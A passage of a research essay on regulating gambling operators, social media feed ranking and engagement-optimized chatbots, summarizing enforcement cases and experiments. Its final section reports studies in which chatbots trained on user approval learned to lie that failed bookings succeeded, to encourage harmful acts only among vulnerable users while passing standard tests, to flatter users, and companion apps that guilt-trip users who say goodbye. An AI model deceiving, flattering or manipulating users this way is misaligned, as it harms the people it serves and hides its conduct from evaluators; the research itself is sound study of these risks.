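By 2023, the Kindred group owned both 32Red and Platinum Gaming, which ran Unibet in Britain. The Gambling Commission (2023) found that 32Red was now talking to customers and logging the conversations, but the conversations were superficial and staff took customers' word that they could afford to gamble. One customer had lost £36,000 in a week. People 32Red had barred could still open accounts at Unibet, so the group could keep earning from them.

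Platinum's next penalty covered conduct from January 2023 to May 2024, mostly after the previous penalty. The Gambling Commission's *£10m fine for online operator Platinum Gaming Limited* (2025) describes a customer who lost £5,000 within 24 hours of registering without the system identifying any risk. Another customer lost more than £31,000 in nine months and hit a monthly loss limit six times, but the company never contacted them.

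Sky twice made the simpler mistake of marketing to customers who had excluded themselves from gambling. In the first case, about 50,000 of these customers received marketing and 736 gambled through duplicate accounts, according to the Racing Post's *Sky Bet hit with £1m penalty over self-exclusion failures*. The Gambling Commission's *£1.17m fine for marketing to vulnerable consumers* (2022) reports that in November 2021 the company emailed an offer of free spins to another 41,395 self-excluded customers. The fine was about £28 for each of them.

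After staff reviewed an account on Betfred's website, it could not come up for review again for seven days. One customer lost £17,900 in the 24 hours after staff contacted them and decided to take no further action. Betfred's £900,000 penalty equals the losses of about 50 such customers. Operators also face the cost of audits, bad publicity and possibly the loss of their licence. Even so, the Behavioural Insights Team's *Use Behavioural Market Design to recalibrate the gambling market* (2022) was probably right that operators' incentives to prevent harm were too weak except in the most extreme cases.

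These records, particularly the logged but superficial conversations at 32Red, fit the multitask model's prediction about duties that cost operators revenue. The cases can't show how common such failures are, because the Gambling Commission publishes what goes wrong rather than a random sample of operators. They also can't show that operators treat their biggest spenders worst, because investigators look for large losses.

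Betfred's record also allows a rough comparison between the two kinds of rule. In October 2025 its online company paid £240,000 because some of its slots celebrated losses as wins or failed to show players their net position. The company removed the games at once, according to the Gambling Commission's *£240,000 fine for Petfre (Gibraltar) Limited* (2025). Its monitoring took much longer to fix. The regulator assessed the company in May and June 2024 and gave it credit for a swift action plan, yet the company had no automatic response to strong signs of harm until December 2025. However, dropping a few games from a large catalogue is much easier and cheaper than restricting heavy customers. Operators can also break design rules for years, as the cheerful sounds that Myles and colleagues recorded in 2024 show.

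### Self-exclusion and limits set in advance

Self-exclusion is appealing because the customer has already asked for help and the operator only has to refuse them. In Victoria, bans last six to 24 months, but venues relied on staff to recognise excluded gamblers from photographs. One gambler told Rintoul and colleagues that a security guard had let them in. Another gambled at a venue that was supposed to refuse her, then phoned from home to ask staff to look out for her picture next time.

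Online accounts carry a name and payment details, which should make bans easier to enforce. But a ban has to cover every account a person holds across a corporate group, and in 2025 the operator 888 paid £33,075 for failing to link customers' accounts. Venues also still have trouble enforcing bans, and in August 2026 the Gambling Commission fined Holland Park Leisure, which runs adult gaming centres, £150,000 for self-exclusion failures (Dawson, 2026, *Gambling Commission fines AGC operator over self-exclusion failings*).

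Even when operators enforce self-exclusion, it is hard to establish whether it reduces harm. People sign up when their gambling is at its worst, and many would cut back afterwards anyway, so comparing their losses before and after makes self-exclusion look more effective than it is. Selin and Kauppila (2026), in *Context matters*, accept that self-exclusion may help people with severe problems but point out that it depends on those people taking the first step. They also note that reviews of gambling interventions keep finding a lack of high-quality evidence. Because they synthesize 37 interview-based and other qualitative studies, they can explain why measures succeed or fail but not how much they reduce losses.

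Under pre-commitment, gamblers set a limit before they start playing. If limits are voluntary, the gamblers who most need one may never set one. If gamblers can raise their limit during a session, they will be tempted to do so when it matters most. A binding limit for everyone avoids both problems, but gamblers can still move to another operator unless the limit applies there too. Rintoul and colleagues favour a universal system in which gamblers choose a loss limit before each session and can't continue once they reach it.

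A deposit limit can fail because of how it is calculated. The online casino Videoslots gave one customer a limit of £2,000 a month, but the customer lost £7,500 in 18 days. Videoslots applied its limits by calendar month and didn't count initial deposits, so the £2,000 limit bore little relation to what the customer could lose.

Operators can also use limits to identify customers who may be at risk. At Platinum Gaming, a new customer exceeded a £2,500 loss limit within 16 minutes of registering. Despite this very clear warning sign, the system did not treat the customer as potentially at risk.

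There is much less evidence on whether binding limits reduce total losses outside Norway. Even Norway's experience doesn't establish that limits reduce losses, because they were only one of several changes there.

### Algorithms that flag risky play

Gambling companies have promised for well over a decade that software will spot problems early. Bedford describes a collaboration between the betting company Bwin and academic researchers, and PlayScan, a tool from the Swedish state gambling company. The developers of both hoped to recognise people in trouble before they qualified for a diagnosis.

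Part of the difficulty is that most customers don't have a gambling problem, so even a fairly accurate algorithm will wrongly flag many of them. Bedford cites a problem gambling rate of 8.5% among people who play slots, casino games or bingo online. Suppose an algorithm catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 customers, it will flag 68 of the 85 with problems and about 92 of the 915 without. Automatically restricting everyone it flags would therefore annoy many customers who don't have a problem and cost the operator money without any benefit to them.

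The operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. If it then catches 40% of problem gamblers and wrongly flags 2% of other customers, it flags about 18 people by mistake instead of 92, but misses 51 problem gamblers instead of 17. An operator and a regulator could disagree in good faith about the right threshold, but the operator also earns more from the higher one. British rules let each company define a "strong indicator of harm", which gives it considerable freedom to choose its threshold. Betfred's policy had not clearly defined the term.

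An algorithm could also identify people perfectly while the messages it triggers have no effect. A proper evaluation would therefore compare flagged customers who receive an intervention with similar flagged customers who don't, and follow their losses across all operators.

### The new financial risk checks

In July 2026 the Gambling Commission decided to introduce financial risk assessments, which use data from credit reference agencies to find high spenders with defaults, arrears or debt management plans. High spenders are two to four times as likely as other consumers to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted in the past year.

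The pilot's second stage covered 860,000 accounts and about 1.7 million checks, according to InterGame's *Gambling Commission claims more financial risk check success*. The agencies could assess 97% of people above the spending thresholds without asking them for documents, compared with the 80% the government had predicted. This answers a practical objection from customers and the industry, who feared intrusive demands for bank statements, but it doesn't show that anyone lost less money.

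The first stage is cautious, covering only the largest operators and mostly customers whose net deposits exceed £5,000 in 24 hours, or £2,500 for high-risk groups such as people under 25. A 40-year-old could deposit £4,000 a day for 30 days, £120,000 in all, without triggering an assessment, although the operator's other duties would still apply. The thresholds will eventually fall to £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days for people aged 25 and over, and to lower amounts for younger adults.

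The operator must run the check but decides what to do with the result, such as sending fewer offers or helping the customer set a deposit limit. The Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026) confirms that during the early stages, the regulator won't penalize an operator for failing to act after an assessment. This gives companies time to learn how to use the data, but it makes acting on the result, which is harder and more expensive than running the check, nearly optional for now.

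Companies first developed player tracking for marketing, and Bedford worries that data on what customers can afford would be valuable for that too. She also expects the checks to fall hardest on people who are already disadvantaged and closely watched. The Gambling Commission forbids commercial use of the new data, but that ban is itself a conduct rule that has to be enforced.

### What conduct rules can do that machine rules cannot

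32Red gave bonuses to a customer who admitted to spending too much, and no setting on a slot machine would have prevented that. Machine rules also treat everyone alike. A fast online slots player loses an average of £144 an hour at £2 a spin, which some people can afford and others need for next month's rent. Only a rule that takes account of the customer's circumstances can treat them differently.

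Rules on operators' conduct are easier to enforce now that accounts track customers' gambling. Researchers in Melbourne had to sit in pubs and watch, but British investigators could use account records to establish how much a customer lost in a day and whether the operator responded. Operators of feeds and chat companions keep similar records.

The enforcement cases also make conduct rules look worse than they are, because penalty notices describe operators' failures and leave out the customers they helped in time. When the Gambling Commission fined Platinum, it said the industry as a whole had made progress in reducing unchecked high spending. Most operators that responded to the Commission's review of the simpler financial vulnerability checks said the checks gave them useful information and often led them to contact people at risk earlier, according to Focus Gaming News' *Financial checks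 caused no unintended consequences for most operators, Gambling Commission says*. Operators have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible.

The comparison with machine rules is also somewhat unfair because studies of stake caps and machine removals mostly measure whether gambling fell, while studies of conduct rules mostly measure whether operators complied. Operators can comply fully with a machine rule that has little effect, as may be true of Britain's 2025 stake limits, and a conduct duty that they perform badly may still help some people a lot.

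Few studies test both approaches in the same market. Victoria's change to cash withdrawals comes close, but the state removed cash machines and the daily withdrawal limit at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The Behavioural Insights Team wants operators and the regulator to run experiments routinely. They could, for example, randomly assign customers who show signs of harm to an automatic loss limit, a call from trained staff, or both, and compare their total losses over the following year. The trial would need data from several operators to detect whether customers moved their gambling elsewhere.

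## Experiments that change what a feed optimizes

Social media operators routinely assign users to different rules at random, which gambling researchers can rarely do with customers. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. Most are short and help the operator decide which changes to launch. Independent researchers have recently started to run their own experiments, often with browser extensions that rearrange a feed before the user sees it.

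These experiments measure how long people use a platform, what they think about politics, and how they feel. A new ranking can change one of these outcomes without changing the others, or improve one and worsen another, though public debate tends to merge them.

### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the independent experiments. The experiment ran on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, during and after the US presidential election campaign. Three of its five rankings came from a competition among researchers, and the organizers chose the other two. A browser extension intercepted the 30 to 50 posts at the top of each feed and sent them to a server, which reordered them, removed some or added others. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including a control group of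 2,729 who kept their ordinary feeds.

The main political outcome was affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Averaged over the five rankings, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap narrowed by 1.5 points, roughly as much as it has been widening every two and a half years in the United States.

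| Ranking | Change to the feed | Polarization | Estimated time on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that software rated as compassionate, curious or reasoned | No significant change | Up |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and moral outrage | Down 0.042 SD | Up |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones where liberals or conservatives take the other side's usual view | No significant change | Up |
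| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | No significant change | Down |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources | Down 0.044 SD | Up |

The rankings barely changed how much time people spent on the platforms. Across all five rankings, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The increase on X is surprising if its operator had already tuned the feed to hold people as long as possible. Stray and colleagues conclude that not every platform faces a trade-off between what is good for society and what is good for business.

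The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, but participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Add News had both the largest estimated reduction in polarization and the largest decline in experience. Reading things they would rather not see may make people less hostile to their opponents.

The political result could be due to chance, since it only just passed the usual 5% threshold and was one of ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect on ten independent outcomes, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one appeared significant. However, all five estimates pointed towards less polarization, and earlier experiments found effects of similar size. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups.

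The experiment also changed the objective only partly. The platforms still used their own ranking systems to choose which posts reached the extension, and those systems kept learning from what participants did. Participants' phones showed the ordinary feeds throughout.

### Fewer hostile posts on X

A narrower change had a somewhat clearer effect on polarization. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of a paper that *Science* published in 2025, describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 American users of X. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. After three days with everyone's feed unchanged, a browser extension moved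 hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group.

Moving the hostile posts down the feed cut participants' exposure to them by 91%. These participants ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, while those who saw more of them ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The first effect is quite uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. But reducing and increasing exposure had opposite effects, which makes it more likely that the posts themselves were responsible.

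In short surveys that Piccardi and colleagues placed in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger (by 5 points out of 100) and less sadness (by almost 4). When the researchers asked afterwards how people had felt while using social media that week, they found no significant difference. A feed can apparently upset people for a moment without changing how they remember the week, so an experiment that measures emotions only at the end may miss this harm.

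The preprint reports no significant change in time spent, visits, likes or reposts, and suggests that any effect would be small. That suggestion seems too confident. Among people who saw more hostile posts, the repost rate was 1.07%, compared with 0.52% in their control group. The experiment was too small to rule out a real difference of that size, which would matter a great deal to an operator.

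### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

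For people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also made their views on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, they gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and were more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties and affective polarization did not change significantly.

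Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between switching it on and switching it off partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists, whose posts would then appear in the chronological feed too. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed.

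This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't randomize which feed people used at the start. Most users were on the algorithmic feed, which was the default, so many of those on the chronological one had presumably chosen it and may have differed in other ways. The political effect also can't be attributed to engagement optimization alone, because X's algorithm includes everything else the company built into it. The results still suggest that a rule letting people opt out of an algorithm may do little to undo its earlier effects.

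The algorithm made X more engaging and shifted some political views, but neither switch significantly changed people's wellbeing. On average, people were about as satisfied with their lives as before.

### The dispute over Meta's election experiments

Gauthier and colleagues were partly responding to well-known experiments from the 2020 US election, which academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. One experiment replaced the algorithmic feed with a nearly chronological one for some consenting users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that these users' time on Facebook fell by 20% and on Instagram by 10% over three months. The experimenters detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. Related experiments, which removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources,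 also left attitudes unchanged.

Company experiments support the results on time. Twitter had kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling.

The political results are harder to interpret. In a *Nature* commentary, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, Garcia (2023) concluded that the studies showed the limits of changing feed algorithms to reduce polarization. But three months without an algorithm may not reverse years of exposure to it, particularly if people keep following the accounts it led them to. The results from X support this objection, though they come from a different platform three years later.

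A second problem is that a chronological feed removes more than engagement ranking. Facebook's ordinary ranking also demotes content the company considers low quality. On the nearly chronological feed, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from an institute at George Washington University, notes that users also saw less uncivil content on Facebook. These changes could have affected attitudes in opposite directions and cancelled each other out, so finding no effect doesn't show that engagement ranking itself is harmless.

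Experiments on individual users also cannot detect what happens when an algorithm changes for everyone. Politicians and journalists write posts that they expect the ranking to reward. If a platform stopped rewarding outrage, they might write less of it, and even users with chronological feeds would then see the difference. Stray and colleagues expect such effects to make a platform-wide change more powerful than their own results suggest, but these experiments did not measure them.

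The later work has shown that feeds can influence political attitudes, at least on X. It has not overturned Meta's finding that a chronological feed has little effect on existing users' attitudes, and Gauthier and colleagues essentially reproduced that finding.

### Ranking by what users say they want

An operator could replace the engagement objective with users' stated preferences instead of removing it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues examined how this might change Twitter. For each of 806 users, they collected the top ten tweets from the user's engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, in February 2023. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each had come from.

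The engagement-ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side than the chronological ones, both by 0.24 standard deviations. The political tweets among them were 0.75 standard deviations angrier. Reading the engagement-ranked tweets made people feel angrier and worse about their opponents, but also slightly happier.

Users liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the political ones less, by 0.18. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulse and reflection predicts this gap between what people engage with and what they say they want, but it appeared only for political content. Twitter's algorithm was reasonably good at finding other tweets that people said they wanted.

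Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed. For each user, they kept the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that the user most wanted to see more of. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side. It contained fewer attacks on the user's own party and about as many on the opposing party. A feed that gives people what they ask for may therefore be more pleasant but also more one-sided.

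A small adjustment avoided this trade-off in the simulation. Users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so some tweets tied for a place in the feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility to the other side fell considerably without any increase in tweets from the user's own side. The result is encouraging, but nobody used either version of the feed. The simulated feeds also drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them already selected for engagement, so they may differ a lot from what an operator could build.

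The simulation can't show whether people would spend less time on such a feed or feel better after months of using it. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) combined surveys of young American adults with exercises in arranging a feed. It also found stated preferences promising, but as a complement to engagement ranking rather than a replacement.

### Surveys, quality ratings and approval across groups

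Operators already use several signals besides engagement. They ask a random sample of users about particular posts and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. They also use paid reviewers or software to rate the quality of posts, for instance to demote clickbait. A third method, often called bridging, favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Cunningham and colleagues held a workshop with staff from seven platforms and report that five used surveys about individual posts in some form.

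Surveys come closest to asking users what is good for them, but few people respond. One platform's models for predicting survey answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers, which means they explained about 4% of the variation. Wording also matters, because a standard as low as "worth your time" is met by most posts.

Two recent experiments at Meta tested how surveys affect engagement and how often users come back. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. If the system predicted more than a 76% chance of a positive answer for a video, it added a fixed bonus to the video's score, and if the chance was below 38%, it subtracted points. All other scores stayed the same. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by just 0.03%, but reports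 of bad content fell by about 1.4% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar change based on whether videos matched users' interests. In a test with over 10 million people, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. But the new ranking was designed to raise survey ratings, so they are weak evidence of whether users were better off.

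Both experiments kept engagement as the main objective. Their results suggest that operators can respond to some of what users say they want at no commercial cost, and perhaps at a profit, which also explains why operators do so voluntarily. A rule would matter more for signals that operators could use to help users but that wouldn't bring those users back.

Bakhshi and colleagues tested how well different survey questions helped predict whether a user would return the next day. A model without a survey was right 78% of the time. Adding the question about returning raised this to 83%, but adding a question about whether the video was worth the user's time left it at 78%. An operator that chose its survey by this test would keep the question that mostly measures future use and discard the one that comes closer to measuring welfare.

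The evidence on quality ratings is older but covers longer periods. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality adjustments, leaving in more clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month, these users were more active than others on most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

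Such reversals are unusual. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the results after two weeks and after two months led to the same launch decision 95% of the time. Quality signals are one of the few known exceptions, so an operator that tests a quality rule for two weeks may in good faith overestimate how much the rule would reduce use. The long-run increase in use benefits the operator, but as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, it doesn't necessarily mean that users are better off.

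Evidence for bridging, which favors content approved of across groups, is mixed. An internal Facebook study found that comments with engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be much better than those that appealed to only one side. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, however, Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to this idea, did not significantly reduce polarization. It was also the only ranking that significantly reduced time on X, so an operator that adopts it may lose some use.

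None of these signals has produced a measurable improvement in general wellbeing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as wellbeing and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. An experiment that compares simple averages needs about 6,300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. Most independent experiments are smaller, so they can rule out large average benefits but not small ones.

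Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. If a change improved the wellbeing of the worst-affected 5% of users by half a standard deviation and did nothing for anyone else, the average would rise by only 0.025 standard deviations. A feed full of diet videos, for example, may be harmless to most people and dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. To detect such effects, researchers would have to recruit enough vulnerable users to study them separately.

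### Adding a feature while the objective stays the same

A regulator can require a reminder or ban a feature without changing the ranking objective. An experiment on a large Chinese short-video app shows how this can go wrong. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a week in 2022, the app slightly raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The study compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

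Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think the algorithm had been showing some users too little celebrity content. When those users watched the reminders, the algorithm learned that they liked celebrities and showed them more celebrity videos. This explanation fits the lasting effect and the changes they found in people's feeds, although they inferred it from behaviour rather than by examining the algorithm itself.

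A plain message might have worked better than a friendly celebrity, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model a break helps when it has little appeal of its own, and these videos evidently had plenty. But the operator hadn't changed the objective, so the system used responses to videos asking people to stop watching as data on what they would watch. The result confirms that a feed can adapt around a feature in a way that a slot machine can't.

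Interruptions outside the feed avoid that problem. In a seven-day study of 104 people on four short-video platforms, *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) compared a pop-up with visual or physical obstacles to scrolling that gradually increased. The pop-up was effective at first. But a week is too short to establish whether any of these interruptions changes a habit, and comparing them with one another shows which works best, not how much time they save.

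Less time in one app may also mean more time in another. *SwitchTube* (2026) tested three versions of an app for watching YouTube videos but did not track time spent on YouTube itself, so people may have used a version less because it satisfied them sooner or because they went back to YouTube. The paper cites earlier work in which productivity tools on one platform did not shift time to others, which is reassuring but not specific to video.

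Other features change a narrow outcome without affecting wellbeing. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative comparison with other people fell by 2%, but general wellbeing did not change. Only 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. A rule that only requires operators to offer a protective setting is therefore likely to reach very few people.

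### How this evidence compares with the gambling experiments

These experiments are mostly stronger than the ones on gambling machines. The comparison of machines in the Sydney clubs covered 210 people in single sessions, whereas the best feed experiments followed thousands of people for weeks or months. They also measured wellbeing directly, which almost none of the gambling experiments did.

Changes to a feed have effects comparable to those of limits on gambling machines only when the changes are drastic. The $1 maximum bet in Sydney reduced losses by about a quarter of the average session's loss, and the nearly chronological feed reduced time on Facebook by a fifth. Stray and colleagues reordered posts within an algorithmic feed, which changed use by seconds a day. Replacing engagement with a somewhat better objective may therefore do little to help people who want to spend less time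 online, even if it improves what they see.

A fall in use is also weaker evidence of benefit than a fall in gambling losses. Someone who spends ten minutes less on Facebook may have avoided time they would have regretted, or may have missed news from a friend. To support a rule as strongly as lower gambling losses do, the feed experiments would need to show improved wellbeing, and so far they have not.

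Participants in the extension studies could avoid the change by using their phones, much as players in Sydney could switch machines. Gambling researchers partly overcame this problem by comparing whole regions, as in Finland. A similar test for feeds would change the ranking for everyone in some regions and leave it unchanged in others. It could also show whether local politicians and news outlets began to post differently, which experiments on scattered individuals cannot.

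## Experiments on chatbots trained or designed to hold users

A feed selects from existing posts, but a chat companion writes its own messages, so optimizing it for engagement could produce flattery, guilt-tripping or lies. Some researchers train a model to win approval and examine what it writes. Others test a single feature, such as how the chatbot replies when a user says goodbye, or give people a chatbot for several weeks and measure how they feel.

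Whether optimizing for engagement can produce manipulation, how common manipulation is, and how much harm it does are separate questions in these experiments. Optimizing for engagement might produce manipulation even if few products on the market manipulate anyone, and manipulation could be common but do little harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly distinguishes how often a model uses manipulative tactics from how well those tactics change what people believe and do. For example, a chatbot could flatter its users constantly without changing their beliefs or behavior.

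### Longer chats and returning users

To train a chatbot on its users' reactions, an operator records how users respond to each reply, such as with a thumbs-up or another message. Training then makes replies like the successful ones more likely, and the operator repeats the process with the new version. The record doesn't include the reasons for users' reactions, so if someone approves of a reply because it flattered them, training reinforces flattery just as it would reinforce good advice.

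In 2023, the companion app Chai tested which user reaction was best to reward. For 30 days, Irvine and colleagues compared chatbots using three different reward models with a chatbot that had none. Each reward model picked the best of several draft replies, without retraining the chatbot.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
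| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. A subscription business would therefore lose little from a rule against training for longer conversations, because it could keep more customers by rewarding replies that users accept on the first try.

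Chai also varied two settings that a regulator could limit. Choosing each reply from eight drafts instead of four lengthened conversations by about 7%, so a cap on drafts would reduce engagement somewhat. Delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by 3%, and delaying it by two seconds shortened them by 6%. No other chatbot experiment has come closer to testing a minimum spin time. However, Chai measured conversation length in messages, and a delay makes each exchange take longer. If an exchange normally takes 20 seconds, a two-second delay adds 10%, so a user who sends 6% fewer messages still spends about 3% more time in the app.

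Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether users were better off or examine what the winning replies said. Their results show that optimizing a companion for engagement works, but not that it leads to manipulation.

### Learning which users to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined what a model writes after such training. They used other language models to play the users, partly because the same experiment on real people could have been unethical. The chatbot started as a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training. The simulated users rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

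In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The chatbot learned to give such replies. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When users asked about politics, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with even extreme views. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

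Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy scenario with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement, since it is unrealistic to assume that everyone does. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave appropriate advice to the rest, because treating the two groups differently earns the most approval. Suppose two of 100 users approve only of encouragement and the other 98 approve only of a warning. A chatbot that warns everyone gets 98 approvals, one that encourages everyone gets two, and one that tells the groups apart gets 100. The gain from targeting the two users is small, but it doesn't lower anyone else's rating.

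The chatbot could tell the groups apart because the users' descriptions contained clues, such as a tendency to depend on the therapist. The effect persisted when the researchers did not tell the model that these users were gullible.

Safeguards worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data was more effective, but in the booking scenario it led the chatbot to talk users out of their trips instead of lying about failed bookings. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the changes. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

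The simulation's most important assumption is that some people reward harmful advice. This is plausible for a small minority, which is enough to produce the result. But the researchers chose scenarios where they expected problems, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The models were also small by current standards, although larger ones in the study behaved similarly. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but it can't show how often this happens in companion apps.

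Competition for an audience can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each message, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. On social media, one trained model beat its original version in about 57.5% of comparisons, but the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%.

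That is an increase of 188.6%, which sounds more alarming than the underlying percentages. The other model also became more engaging, but its disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Across the two models and five kinds of harmful content, nine of the ten rates rose, but none by more than 3.3 percentage points. Some of the errors were minor. In one, the trained model wrote 80 deaths where the news article had reported at least 78.

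El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. This makes simulated audiences a somewhat more credible substitute for real ones. The study did not test companion chatbots, whose users talk to them repeatedly and may reveal much more about themselves.

### Flattery that people prefer

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as a chatbot's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate its users too much. This covers more than agreeing with false statements. If a user confesses to having done something wrong but wants to hear that it was fine, a chatbot can flatter them by disagreeing.

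Cheng and colleagues found that the 11 models they tested approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. One test, described in a 2025 preprint of the work, used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases. That rate is high even if Reddit voters are harsher than most people.

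The preprint also reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. After eight exchanges, those who used a sycophantic version were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the replies 9% better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

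The researchers showed that people give higher ratings to replies that may harm their relationships. They did not train these chatbots on user ratings, but such training would pick up that preference. This may partly explain the flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

Some of the measured difference may come from the comparison chatbot, because hearing a challenge could make people more willing to apologize than they were before the conversation. The experiment also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they later apologized. It still gives better evidence of an effect on real users than the simulations do, and in the preprint the effect varied little with people's personality or attitude to AI.

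### Replies to a goodbye

Companion users sometimes say goodbye before they close the app, so the operator can see when they want to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. Software held a short conversation with each app and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative.

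| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to need the user, hinting at something interesting still to come, and describing a physical attempt to stop the user from leaving. Flourish used none of these tactics. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose.

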